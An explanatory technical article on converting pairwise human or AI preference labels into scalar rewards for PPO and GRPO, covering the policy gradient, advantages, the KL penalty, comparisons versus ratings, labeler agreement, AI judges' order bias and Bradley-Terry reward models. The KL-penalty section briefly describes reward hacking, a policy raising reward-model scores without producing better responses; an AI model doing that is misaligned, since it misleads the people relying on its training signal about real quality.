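# Turning pairwise preference labels into the scalar rewards that PPO and GRPO need

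## What preference labels record and what PPO and GRPO need

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and an optimisation algorithm then adjusts the model to produce more responses like the ones they preferred. Two common algorithms are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a model for mathematical reasoning.

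PPO and GRPO both need a scalar reward, a single number for each response, but a comparison only records an ordering of two responses. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, put this mismatch first among the weaknesses of current RLHF. They argue that the usual conversion produces rewards whose sizes aren't comparable across prompts, which can cause errors in training.

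### What one label contains

Some prompts have no uniquely right answer, such as "Write a short note declining a wedding invitation." Response A is warm and brief, while response B is polite but stiff. A labeler reads both and picks A. The resulting preference pair contains the prompt, the two responses, and one bit recording that the labeler picked A over B.

There are good reasons to ask raters only which of two responses is better. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still choose confidently between two responses. Lambert adds, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, that judging is far easier than writing, so people can often recognise the better of two answers even when they could not have written it. Some interfaces do collect more than one bit per comparison, but according to Lambert almost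 everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

The bit doesn't record how much better A is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that asking many people wouldn't reliably recover this, because the size of a majority measures agreement rather than importance. A 95% majority therefore need not mean a bigger gap than a 55% majority. Nearly everyone will prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with it, and nearly everyone will prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The vote shares are similar, but the medical choice matters far more. Preference datasets also typically hold only one comparison for each pair, so they have no vote shares to use.

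Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm that uses only such orderings can pick the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of available models. In their example, one model wins on two prompts out of three through small improvements worth 0.2 each, while the other fixes a medical error, an improvement worth 100, so counting wins selects the wrong model. This is a worst-case theorem and doesn't show that training on orderings usually goes badly, but it does show that something other than the labels has to settle such trade-offs.

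The bit also doesn't record whether A is good, since both notes might be unusable. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, make this point about systems that generate N responses and return the one with the highest score. A score learned from comparisons can rank the responses, but it can't show whether the top one is acceptable. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable responses that got through more than doubled as N went from 1 to 32.

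Now add two more responses to the wedding prompt, and suppose that someone has trained a reward model, a network that learns from many preference pairs to give each response a scalar reward. Its scores for the four notes are these:

| Response | Description | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| A | warm and brief | 2.0 |
| B | polite but stiff | 1.5 |
| C | polite but rambling | 1.4 |
| D | never actually declines | −0.5 |

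The numbers come from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability that one response beats another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Only the differences are meaningful, so A's score of 2.0 doesn't show that A is good, nor does D's negative score show that D is bad.

### The policy gradient

Why do PPO and GRPO want numbers at all? The answer lies in a short piece of calculus that both share.

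Call the language model under training the policy. For a prompt $x$ it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. If $r(y)$ is the reward of a response, the average reward that the policy earns on this prompt is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y).$$

Training moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises $J$, which is the gradient $\nabla J$. The reward of a fixed text does not depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities contribute:

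$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible responses. Nor can one estimate it by sampling from the policy, because the terms do not carry the weights $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that would make the sum an average over samples. A standard identity fixes that. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, and substituting gives

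$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

This is the policy gradient. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo et al., 2026) derives PPO, GRPO and their many descendants from it. In practice, one samples a response $y$, scores it, and multiplies the score $r(y)$ by $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction in weight space that makes the response more likely. The size of $r(y)$ scales the step, and its sign determines whether the step goes along that direction or against it.

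So every sampled response needs its own multiplier. If the policy generates A, knowing that A beat B doesn't give a value for $r(A)$. The policy also generates new responses throughout training, and no labeler has compared those with anything.

A tiny case shows which parts of the number matter. Shrink the policy to a choice between A and B, with a single weight $\theta$ and $\pi(A) = p = \sigma(\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Then $\nabla \log \pi(A) = 1 - p$ and $\nabla \log \pi(B) = -p$. Start at $p = 0.5$ with the fitted scores 2.0 and 1.5. Sampling A gives a gradient estimate of 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0, and sampling B gives 1.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75. The average is 0.125, and in general it is

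$$p(1-p)\,\big(r(A) - r(B)\big).$$

The expected gradient depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. A preference label omits both how good A is and how much better it is than B. For the gradient on one prompt, only the second omission matters, because the pull towards A is proportional to the difference. A difference of 5.0 would pull ten times as hard as the difference of 0.5. Since all prompts share one set of weights, those with large differences have the most influence on the trained model. This is where Whitfill and Slocum's concern about trade-offs applies to the algorithm.

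### The advantage

The two estimates above, 1.0 and −0.75, are both far from their average of 0.125. Real training has the same problem on a larger scale, and the remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward before multiplying. With $b = 1.75$, sampling A gives 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and sampling B gives (−0.25) × (−0.5) = 0.125. Each estimate now equals the average exactly because the example is so small, but a baseline generally reduces noise for the same reason.

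Subtracting $b$ does not change the average gradient as long as $b$ does not depend on which response was sampled. The subtracted term averages to $b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. *KL for a KL* (2026) gives the same proof token by token.

The natural baseline is the policy's expected reward on this prompt. The advantage is the reward minus this baseline, so it is positive when a response does better than expected and negative when it does worse. PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how they estimate the baseline.

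### PPO in outline

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict expected reward. A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is a sum over those tokens, so PPO gives each token its own advantage. Because the reward model scores only the finished text, the critic predicts the final reward from each partial response. PPO computes a token's advantage by comparing the critic's prediction before that token with its later predictions and the actual reward.

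Sampling from a large model is expensive, and PPO takes several update steps on each batch of responses. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote them. PPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$, the token's probability now divided by its probability when sampled, and it clips the ratio to stop the policy from running away. With $A$ for the advantage, each token contributes

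$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big).$$

If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token had probability 0.10 at sampling time, a positive advantage gives an incentive to raise that probability only up to 0.12, and a negative advantage gives an incentive to lower it only down to 0.08. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The objective averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and −0.39 without clipping or any other limit on policy changes.

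Language models may need clipping less. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, and that turning it off made no meaningful difference. They argue that destructive updates are rare because a pretrained model starts close to sensible behaviour. They also treated the whole response as one action and used the plain policy gradient with a baseline, which beat PPO's win rate (the share of comparisons its responses won) by between 3.2% and 20.3% across their datasets and models. They tested dialogue and summarisation on models such as Llama-7B, so the result may not carry over to today's much larger systems. The simpler method still needs a scalar reward for every response.

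### The KL penalty

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people's preferences, and a policy that climbs its scores for long enough can find responses that raise the score without being better, which is reward hacking. The usual restraint is a frozen copy of the model from the start of training, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, together with a charge for moving away from it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right].$$

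The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalized. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward at each token and add the reward model's score at the last token. Ahmadian and colleagues warn that without any penalty, the model's text loses coherence.

The penalty gives reward a fixed unit, which the labels don't contain. Suppose $\beta = 0.05$ and the policy has raised the log-probability of A by 10 relative to the reference policy while leaving B unchanged. The penalty on A is then 0.5, which equals A's lead over B in the fitted scores. Doubling all four scores preserves their order, but the same penalty now offsets only half of A's lead, so scaling up the scores is equivalent to weakening the penalty.

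### GRPO in outline

The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it costs a great deal of memory, and it has to learn token-by-token predictions from a reward that arrives only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* removed it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and takes the group's own average as the baseline. If $m$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation, a response with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

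$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}.$$

Every token of response $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$. The group's mean reward serves as the baseline, and dividing by the standard deviation has separate effects when the rewards are fitted scores. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping. It normally keeps the KL penalty too, but adds it as a separate term in the objective instead of deducting it from the reward. In the *DeepSeekMath* runs, each group had 64 responses and the KL coefficient $\beta$ was 0.04.

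The two older policies in these formulas are easy to confuse. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the recent version that sampled the group and trails the current policy by a few updates at most, while $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays frozen. Recipes also vary. For example, the five training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) subtract the group mean but use neither the standard deviation nor a KL term.

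*DeepSeekMath* presents GRPO's group comparison as a good match for reward models, since they learn from comparisons between responses to the same question. The two do match in one respect, the missing zero point, because GRPO subtracts the mean and so removes any constant added to all of a prompt's scores. But the spacing between scores remains. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) object in *GOPO* that reward models mainly learn which response is better, whereas GRPO also uses how far apart the scores are.

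### From labels to an update

Some tasks don't need preference labels because a program can check the answer and assign a scalar reward. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), a response earns 1 if a verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. Code has to pass all its tests, and structured data has to fit the required format. A note declining a wedding invitation has no such test, and neither does most of what people want from a chatbot, such as a clear explanation or a kind tone. For those tasks, developers have three ways to update a model using preference labels.

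The most established method is to train a reward model on the preference pairs before reinforcement learning begins. PPO or GRPO then uses the model's scores like any other reward. Scoring a response takes only one pass of the reward model, and the model can score text that no labeler has seen. The drawback is that the sizes of the scores come largely from the Bradley-Terry assumption.

Another option is to compare responses during training, using a pairwise judge instead of a reward model. The judge is a model that takes in two responses together and returns a verdict or a probability. Xu and colleagues compare each new response with a fixed answer to the same prompt and use its probability of winning as the reward in PPO. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method for GRPO, in which the judge gives verdicts on all the responses to a prompt against the same anchor response.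 *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the judge to compare every pair within the group, which takes six comparisons for a group of four, and combines the results into one reward per response. PPO and GRPO still receive one number per response, but that number now depends on which other responses the judge compared it with.

The remaining option is to train on the pairs directly. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known method of this kind, raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one without computing a separate reward. Shen and colleagues place it outside the policy-gradient family because it replaces the objective $J(\theta)$ with one built from the preference data. Basic DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs, so the policy gets no feedback on the new responses it would generate as it changes.

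## Collecting preferences: comparisons, ratings and strength of preference

All of these methods start with labelers judging responses, and the question labelers answer limits every later step. Most projects ask which of two responses is better, even though asking for a rating of each response would give PPO and GRPO a number directly. The usual reason given is that people compare more easily and reliably than they rate, but the evidence for that is mixed.

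### How comparisons became the usual format

The idea goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who published his law of comparative judgment in 1927. Thurstone wanted to measure things that have no natural unit, such as how heavy a weight feels or how extreme an opinion is. People struggle to put numbers on these, but they can say which of two weights feels heavier. He assumed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time, scattered around a typical value $\mu$ with a spread $\sigma$, and that whichever item makes the stronger impression wins. If the impressions follow bell curves with equal spread and don't influence each other, then

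$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An item that wins 76% of its comparisons with another is therefore one $\sigma$ above it. The distance comes entirely from people's inconsistency, because if A won every time the formula would put no limit on its lead. The Bradley-Terry model works in the same way, with a logistic curve in place of $\Phi$.

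Comparisons also avoid the problem that people use number scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, some annotators averaged 2.30 and others as much as 3.65. The share of scores at the ends of the scale, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. Suppose a strict rater would give wedding notes A and B a 3 and a 2, while a generous rater would give them a 5 and a 4. Both prefer A. But if the strict rater sees only A and the generous rater sees only B, B scores higher, 4 to 3. When one person compares the two notes, that person's strictness applies to both, so it doesn't affect which one they prefer.

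Researchers used comparisons in reinforcement learning well before they used them to train chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect, they taught a one-legged robot to do backflips. They chose comparisons because they found people more consistent at comparing clips than at scoring them, though they published no figures for this. They also measured how well a reward model learned from each format when a program supplied the labels. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, where rewards vary widely in size, but neither format was consistently better on Atari. The robotics result suggests that comparisons can be easier for a model to learn from even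 when human rating errors play no part.

OpenAI then applied the method to text, first in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and then, for summaries of Reddit posts, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where labelers marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Two projects in 2022 trained general assistants. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and OpenAI split the rankings into pairs. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn. The interface recorded how strong each preference was, but Anthropic used this only to drop the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Both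 projects therefore trained on binary labels.

### How far labelers agree

In the summarisation project, labelers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons. Two people guessing at random would agree on half, so 72% is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The instruction-following labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Labels that people agree on can also be wrong. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

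Some of the disagreement comes from hard cases. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that the researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the most difficult comparisons, 80% of the easiest, and 95% of those they had discussed. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. A simple model predicts nearly the same gain. If everyone independently picks the better summary 83% of the time, two people agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three agrees with a fourth person 78% of the time. The project still usually bought one label per pair, because three labels on one pair cost as much as one label on each of three pairs.

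Asking a narrower question can also increase agreement between labelers. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 69.0% of comparisons when asked which response was more helpful and 66.5% when asked which was safer, but only 61.65% when asked for one overall preference. Labelers who must weigh helpfulness against safety can disagree about how much each matters as well as about the responses.

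### Is comparing more reliable than rating?

None of those figures shows that ratings would have done worse, because testing that requires collecting both ratings and comparisons. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had 16 students rate machine translations on a five-point scale and 14 students compare the same translations in pairs. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) covers people judging computer-generated gestures. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, took 720 pairs of chatbot responses from Anthropic's dataset and had the same 33 annotators rate and compare them, at different times and in a different order.

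| Study | Material | Agreement on ratings | Agreement on comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | translations | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| *To Rate or Not To Rate* | gestures | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | chatbot responses | 0.48 | 0.43 |

On all three measures, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, but they are different statistics, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. Annotators agreed clearly more when comparing gestures than when rating them, but comparing had no advantage for translations or chatbot responses. The annotators in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* also agreed more when comparing, so the advantage may be larger for things people judge by eye.

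The translation study also tested a simple correction for ratings, which subtracts each rater's own average and divides by that rater's own spread. This raised agreement from 0.23 to 0.28, above the figure for comparisons. Differences in strictness between raters are therefore a problem, but one that can be largely corrected afterwards with enough ratings from each person. The students found comparing slightly easier than rating, scoring them 5.7 and 4.8 for ease on a ten-point scale.

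*JudgmentBench* (2026) reports a much bigger gap. Practising lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written under instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate, so the intended ranking was known. Rankings based on the lawyers' comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with that ranking, compared with 0.150 for rankings based on their scores. Comparing two answers took a median of 1.9 minutes, and scoring one took 4.7. But the lawyers scored each answer against a detailed checklist, which is slower than giving a rating from 1 to 5 and may miss qualities the instructions varied, such as nuance. The time saving also depends on the small number of answers per task. Three answers make three pairs, but ten make 45, and at those speeds comparing every pair would take about 86 minutes, while scoring all ten answers would take 47.

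### Rating and comparing the same responses

Ratings and comparisons of the same responses often disagree, which suggests that the two formats don't measure the same thing. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of responses, using a seven-point scale for the ratings and allowing "equal" as an answer to the comparisons. The two formats gave different results for 59% of pairs. In most of these, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The winner was reversed in 14% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both formats produced a winner.

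Differences between annotators don't fully explain why ratings and comparisons disagree. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, each annotator did both tasks, and the two formats still matched exactly for only 60% of labels. About 12% were reversed. The pairs that divided annotators in one format were mostly not the pairs that divided them in the other. The question seems to change what people attend to. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them penalised the denser one for not following the instructions.

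The choice between ratings and comparisons also affects trained systems. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. A developer who both trains and evaluates with comparisons will therefore see a larger improvement than ratings would show.

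*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a fair comparison of ratings and pairwise preferences as training data. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses, rated each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities, and then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people labeled each pair. The researchers kept the three most similar labels, then dropped the 10% of pairs where even these were far apart and the 22% where the average was zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88, but mostly because the filter removed disagreements, so 0.88 doesn't measure how well people agree on ordinary pairs.

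They then trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the data and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher:

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences as binary labels | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with stronger ones weighted more | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

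Ratings and graded preferences performed about equally well, and discarding the strength of preference hurt performance more than choosing one format over the other. The two formats also complement each other, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness rating. The experiment is limited because annotators saw both responses when rating them, so the ratings were already partly comparisons. RewardBench also tests only which response scores higher, whereas PPO and GRPO use the size of the gap too.

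### What each kind of label keeps

| Label | Records | Costs | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | which response is better | one judgement per pair | size of the difference, ties, absolute quality |
| Choice with a tie | the same, plus "no clear winner" | labelers differ in how readily they call a tie | whether tied responses are good or bad |
| Graded choice | the winner and a rough strength | labelers use the grades differently | absolute quality |
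| Ranking of several responses | a full order | reading all of them together | size of the differences, circular preferences |
| Separate ratings | a level for each response | one judgement per response, and correction for strictness | small differences within one grade |

Ties are awkward because the standard training loss for reward models needs a winner. Bansal and colleagues dropped them before training, which for human comparisons would mean losing 31% of the labels. Christiano and colleagues kept them by counting a tie as half a vote for each clip, and some later losses handle ties explicitly. Wang and colleagues didn't offer a tie option, to stop annotators from avoiding a choice. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* provides some support for this decision. The share of pairs that its annotators called ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who called more ties agreed less with the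 consensus.

Graded labels bring back some of the problems of number scales, since one person's "slightly better" may be another's "better". In the summarisation project, the researchers had to work out a separate confidence cut-off for each labeler, above which that person's labels matched the researchers' own 80% of the time. Grades can also measure different things. That project asked how confident labelers were, while Wang and colleagues asked how much better the response was, and a labeler can be certain that one wedding note is very slightly better than another.

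It also isn't obvious what to do with weak preferences. Anthropic's team dropped them, but the summarisation team found in tests that including low-confidence labels still helped, though less than including confident ones.

A labeler who ranks the four wedding notes produces six pairs, and one who ranks nine responses produces 36, but these pairs aren't independent evidence. Four notes have only 24 possible orders, while six independent choices have 64 possible outcomes, and a labeler who misjudges note D can get three pairs wrong at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that when all such pairs were shuffled into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response turned up in many separate updates. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step solved this. A ranking also can't record circular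 preferences, where someone would choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

### Why pairs share a prompt, and what happens when both responses are bad

In language-model datasets, the two responses in a pair almost always answer the same prompt. If labelers had to compare a note declining a wedding invitation with an explanation of compound interest, they would have to decide how to weigh the quality of the writing against the difficulty and importance of the request. The policy also never has to choose between answers to different prompts, since it only decides how to answer the one it is given. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues compared clips that usually began in different situations, because they couldn't reset their simulations to a chosen state. They acknowledged that this made the comparisons harder to interpret.

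Because the two responses in each pair share a prompt, the labels never compare responses to different prompts. The preference pairs could look exactly the same even if every response to the wedding prompt were terrible and every response to the interest prompt were excellent.

A forced choice also hides the case where both responses are bad, since the better of two unusable notes still enters the dataset as "chosen". A tie option lets the labeler decline to pick, but as Kreutzer and colleagues point out, a tie doesn't show whether both responses are good or both are bad. Wang and colleagues gave annotators a "neither response is valid" button but excluded those answers from the dataset. A Bradley-Terry model can't use them because it learns only from differences between responses. Recording that both responses are bad requires a separate rating, or a yes-or-no question about whether each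 response is acceptable.

### Labels from AI models

Many developers now have an AI model give some or all of the labels, mainly because it is cheap. In 2023 Bansal and colleagues spent about $150 on 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 and $600 on 46,500 comparisons. GPT-3.5 agreed with the majority view of three people on 60.5% of comparisons, where a tie on only one side counted as half an agreement. A fourth person agreed with that majority on 62.7%. Agreement on strength of preference may be worse. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models agreed moderately with people about which response was better but poorly about how much better it was.

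AI judges are also sensitive to order. *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (2025) describes a common failure in which a model picks "response 1" both before and after the two responses swap places. The standard check is to ask in both orders, which doubles the number of queries. If the judge picks note B both times, B wins. If its choice changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie. When Bansal and colleagues did this, 47% of GPT-3.5's comparisons ended up as "equal", against 31% for people. If the judge gives probabilities, the two results can be averaged instead. For example, a 70% chance for B when it comes first and 40% when it comes second average to 55%. Showing each pair once in random order takes half as many queries and stops the bias from favouring one side of the dataset, but individual labels can still be wrong.

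People may have order effects too, but these are harder to detect. Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, which could be due to position or to better responses in second place. Rating each response separately can show which explanation is right. Dsouza and Kovatchev found a similar imbalance in favour of the first response, but those responses also got higher ratings when annotators saw them alone, so the likely cause was quality.

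Swapping the order of the responses doesn't remove a bias toward a feature of the responses themselves, such as length. *The Comparative Trap* reports that AI judges favour long and authoritative-sounding answers more when they compare two responses than when they score each one alone. This would be a reason to prefer separate scores, though comparisons can still work better than other alternatives. In *JudgmentBench*, GPT-5.4 recovered the intended order of the legal answers better by comparing them than by filling in the checklist. However, the orderings from its comparisons had a correlation of 0.375 with the lawyers' orderings, compared with 0.611 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

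## Fitting and testing a Bradley-Terry reward model

Whether the labels come from people or from an AI judge, the usual next step is to fit scores that predict them. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a score $r$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

With the scores given earlier for the wedding notes, A (2.0) beats B (1.5) with probability σ(0.5), or 62%, and beats D (−0.5) with probability σ(2.5), or 92%. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s for rating tournament players. Elo chess ratings use the same formula in different units, so a score gap of 1.0 equals about 174 Elo points.

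### Where the logistic curve comes from

The Bradley-Terry model follows from Thurstone's assumptions if the noise is Gumbel instead of normal. The Gumbel distribution looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Suppose the impressions of A and B are $r(A) + \varepsilon_A$ and $r(B) + \varepsilon_B$, where the noise terms are independent and each satisfies $P(\varepsilon \le t) = \exp(-e^{-t})$.

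Write $\Delta$ for the gap $r(A) - r(B)$. A wins when $\varepsilon_B$ is below $\varepsilon_A + \Delta$, and for a given $\varepsilon_A$ this has probability $\exp(-e^{-\Delta} e^{-\varepsilon_A})$. The density of $\varepsilon_A$ is $e^{-\varepsilon}\exp(-e^{-\varepsilon})$. Averaging over it, with the substitution $u = e^{-\varepsilon}$, gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\varepsilon} \exp\big(-e^{-\varepsilon}(1 + e^{-\Delta})\big)\, d\varepsilon = \int_0^\infty e^{-u(1 + e^{-\Delta})}\, du = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}} = \sigma(\Delta).$$

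*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) applies this to labeling by assuming that every response has a fixed true utility, each labeler adds a personal bias to it, and the labeler picks the response with the higher total. The randomness comes from which labeler gets the pair. Nobody has shown that labelers' biases follow a Gumbel distribution. Researchers prefer the logistic curve to Thurstone's mainly because it is easier to work with and has fitted game results well.

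The scale of the scores also depends on how noisy the labels are. If labelers became twice as consistent, the same difference in quality would produce a score gap twice as large.

### The loss and its gradient

Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. A label with winner $w$ and loser $l$ has probability $\sigma(r(w) - r(l))$. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product over all labels into a sum, and each pair contributes the loss

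$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(w) - r(l)\big).$$

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ is $-(1 - \sigma(\Delta))$. If $\phi$ stands for the weights of the reward model, the gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_\phi L = -\big(1 - \sigma(r(w) - r(l))\big)\,\big(\nabla_\phi r(w) - \nabla_\phi r(l)\big).$$

A training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The strength of the push is $1 - \sigma(r(w) - r(l))$, the probability that the model had given to the opposite outcome:

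| Label | Winner's score minus loser's | Loss | Strength of push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over D | 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| A over B | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| B over A | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| D over A | −2.5 | 2.58 | 0.92 |

Pairs whose labels the model already predicts confidently have little effect on training. Labels that contradict the model's predictions produce the largest updates, which can correct the model's mistakes but also make it fit labeling errors.

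### The network

The function $r$ is usually a language model that can already follow instructions, with its next-token prediction layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The network reads the prompt and one response, and its output after the last token is the score. In training, it processes the chosen and rejected responses separately with the same weights, and the loss depends only on the difference between their scores. During reinforcement learning, it scores each response the policy writes without needing a second one for comparison.

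The network scores each response separately, so it has none of the position bias that affects AI judges. Separate scoring also means it can't represent circular preferences, because if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C.

The choice of starting model can matter more than its size. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from many starting models and found that those built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct judged maths answers better than those built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is ten times larger. They also compared two collections of preference pairs. One helped more with factual accuracy and the other with safety, and training on both gave better average results than either alone.

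### A small fit

Suppose four people compare A and B, and three pick A. The total loss is $-3\log\sigma(\Delta) - \log\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is A's reward minus B's. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(\Delta) = 3/4$, so the loss is lowest when $\Delta = \ln 3$, or about 1.10.

If all four labels favor A, the loss is $-4\log\sigma(\Delta)$. It is 1.25 at a gap of 1, 0.19 at a gap of 3 and 0.03 at a gap of 5, and it keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. Unanimous labels are common, because most pairs in a preference dataset have only one label, and a single label is always unanimous.

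The scores stay finite in practice mainly because all pairs share one network. Suppose 4,000 pairs of notes are each compared once, the notes in each pair differ only in warmth, and the warmer note wins 3,000 times. A network that can recognise warmth but can't tell the pairs apart fits these labels best by scoring the warmer note 1.10 higher. Disagreement between similar pairs therefore keeps the scores finite, just as conflicting labels on a single pair would.

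A large network can tell the pairs apart, though, so if it trains on them for long enough it can memorise each label, and the gaps start growing again. To prevent this, developers usually stop after one pass through the data. Malik and colleagues found that this is sometimes too cautious, since eight of their eighteen best models had trained for two passes. Developers can also penalise large weights or large scores.

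### How one comparison per response can be enough

The Bradley-Terry model was made for players who compete often. In the conference version of *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by people's votes. The leaderboard had 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each chatbot. A reward model's training data typically has half as many comparisons as responses, because each response appears in only one pair.

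Estimating a separate score for each of $N$ players from random comparisons requires at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. For 80,000 responses that is roughly 900,000, but 80,000 responses in separate pairs provide only 40,000. Separate scores would also be useless for reinforcement learning, because responses that the policy hasn't written yet would have no score.

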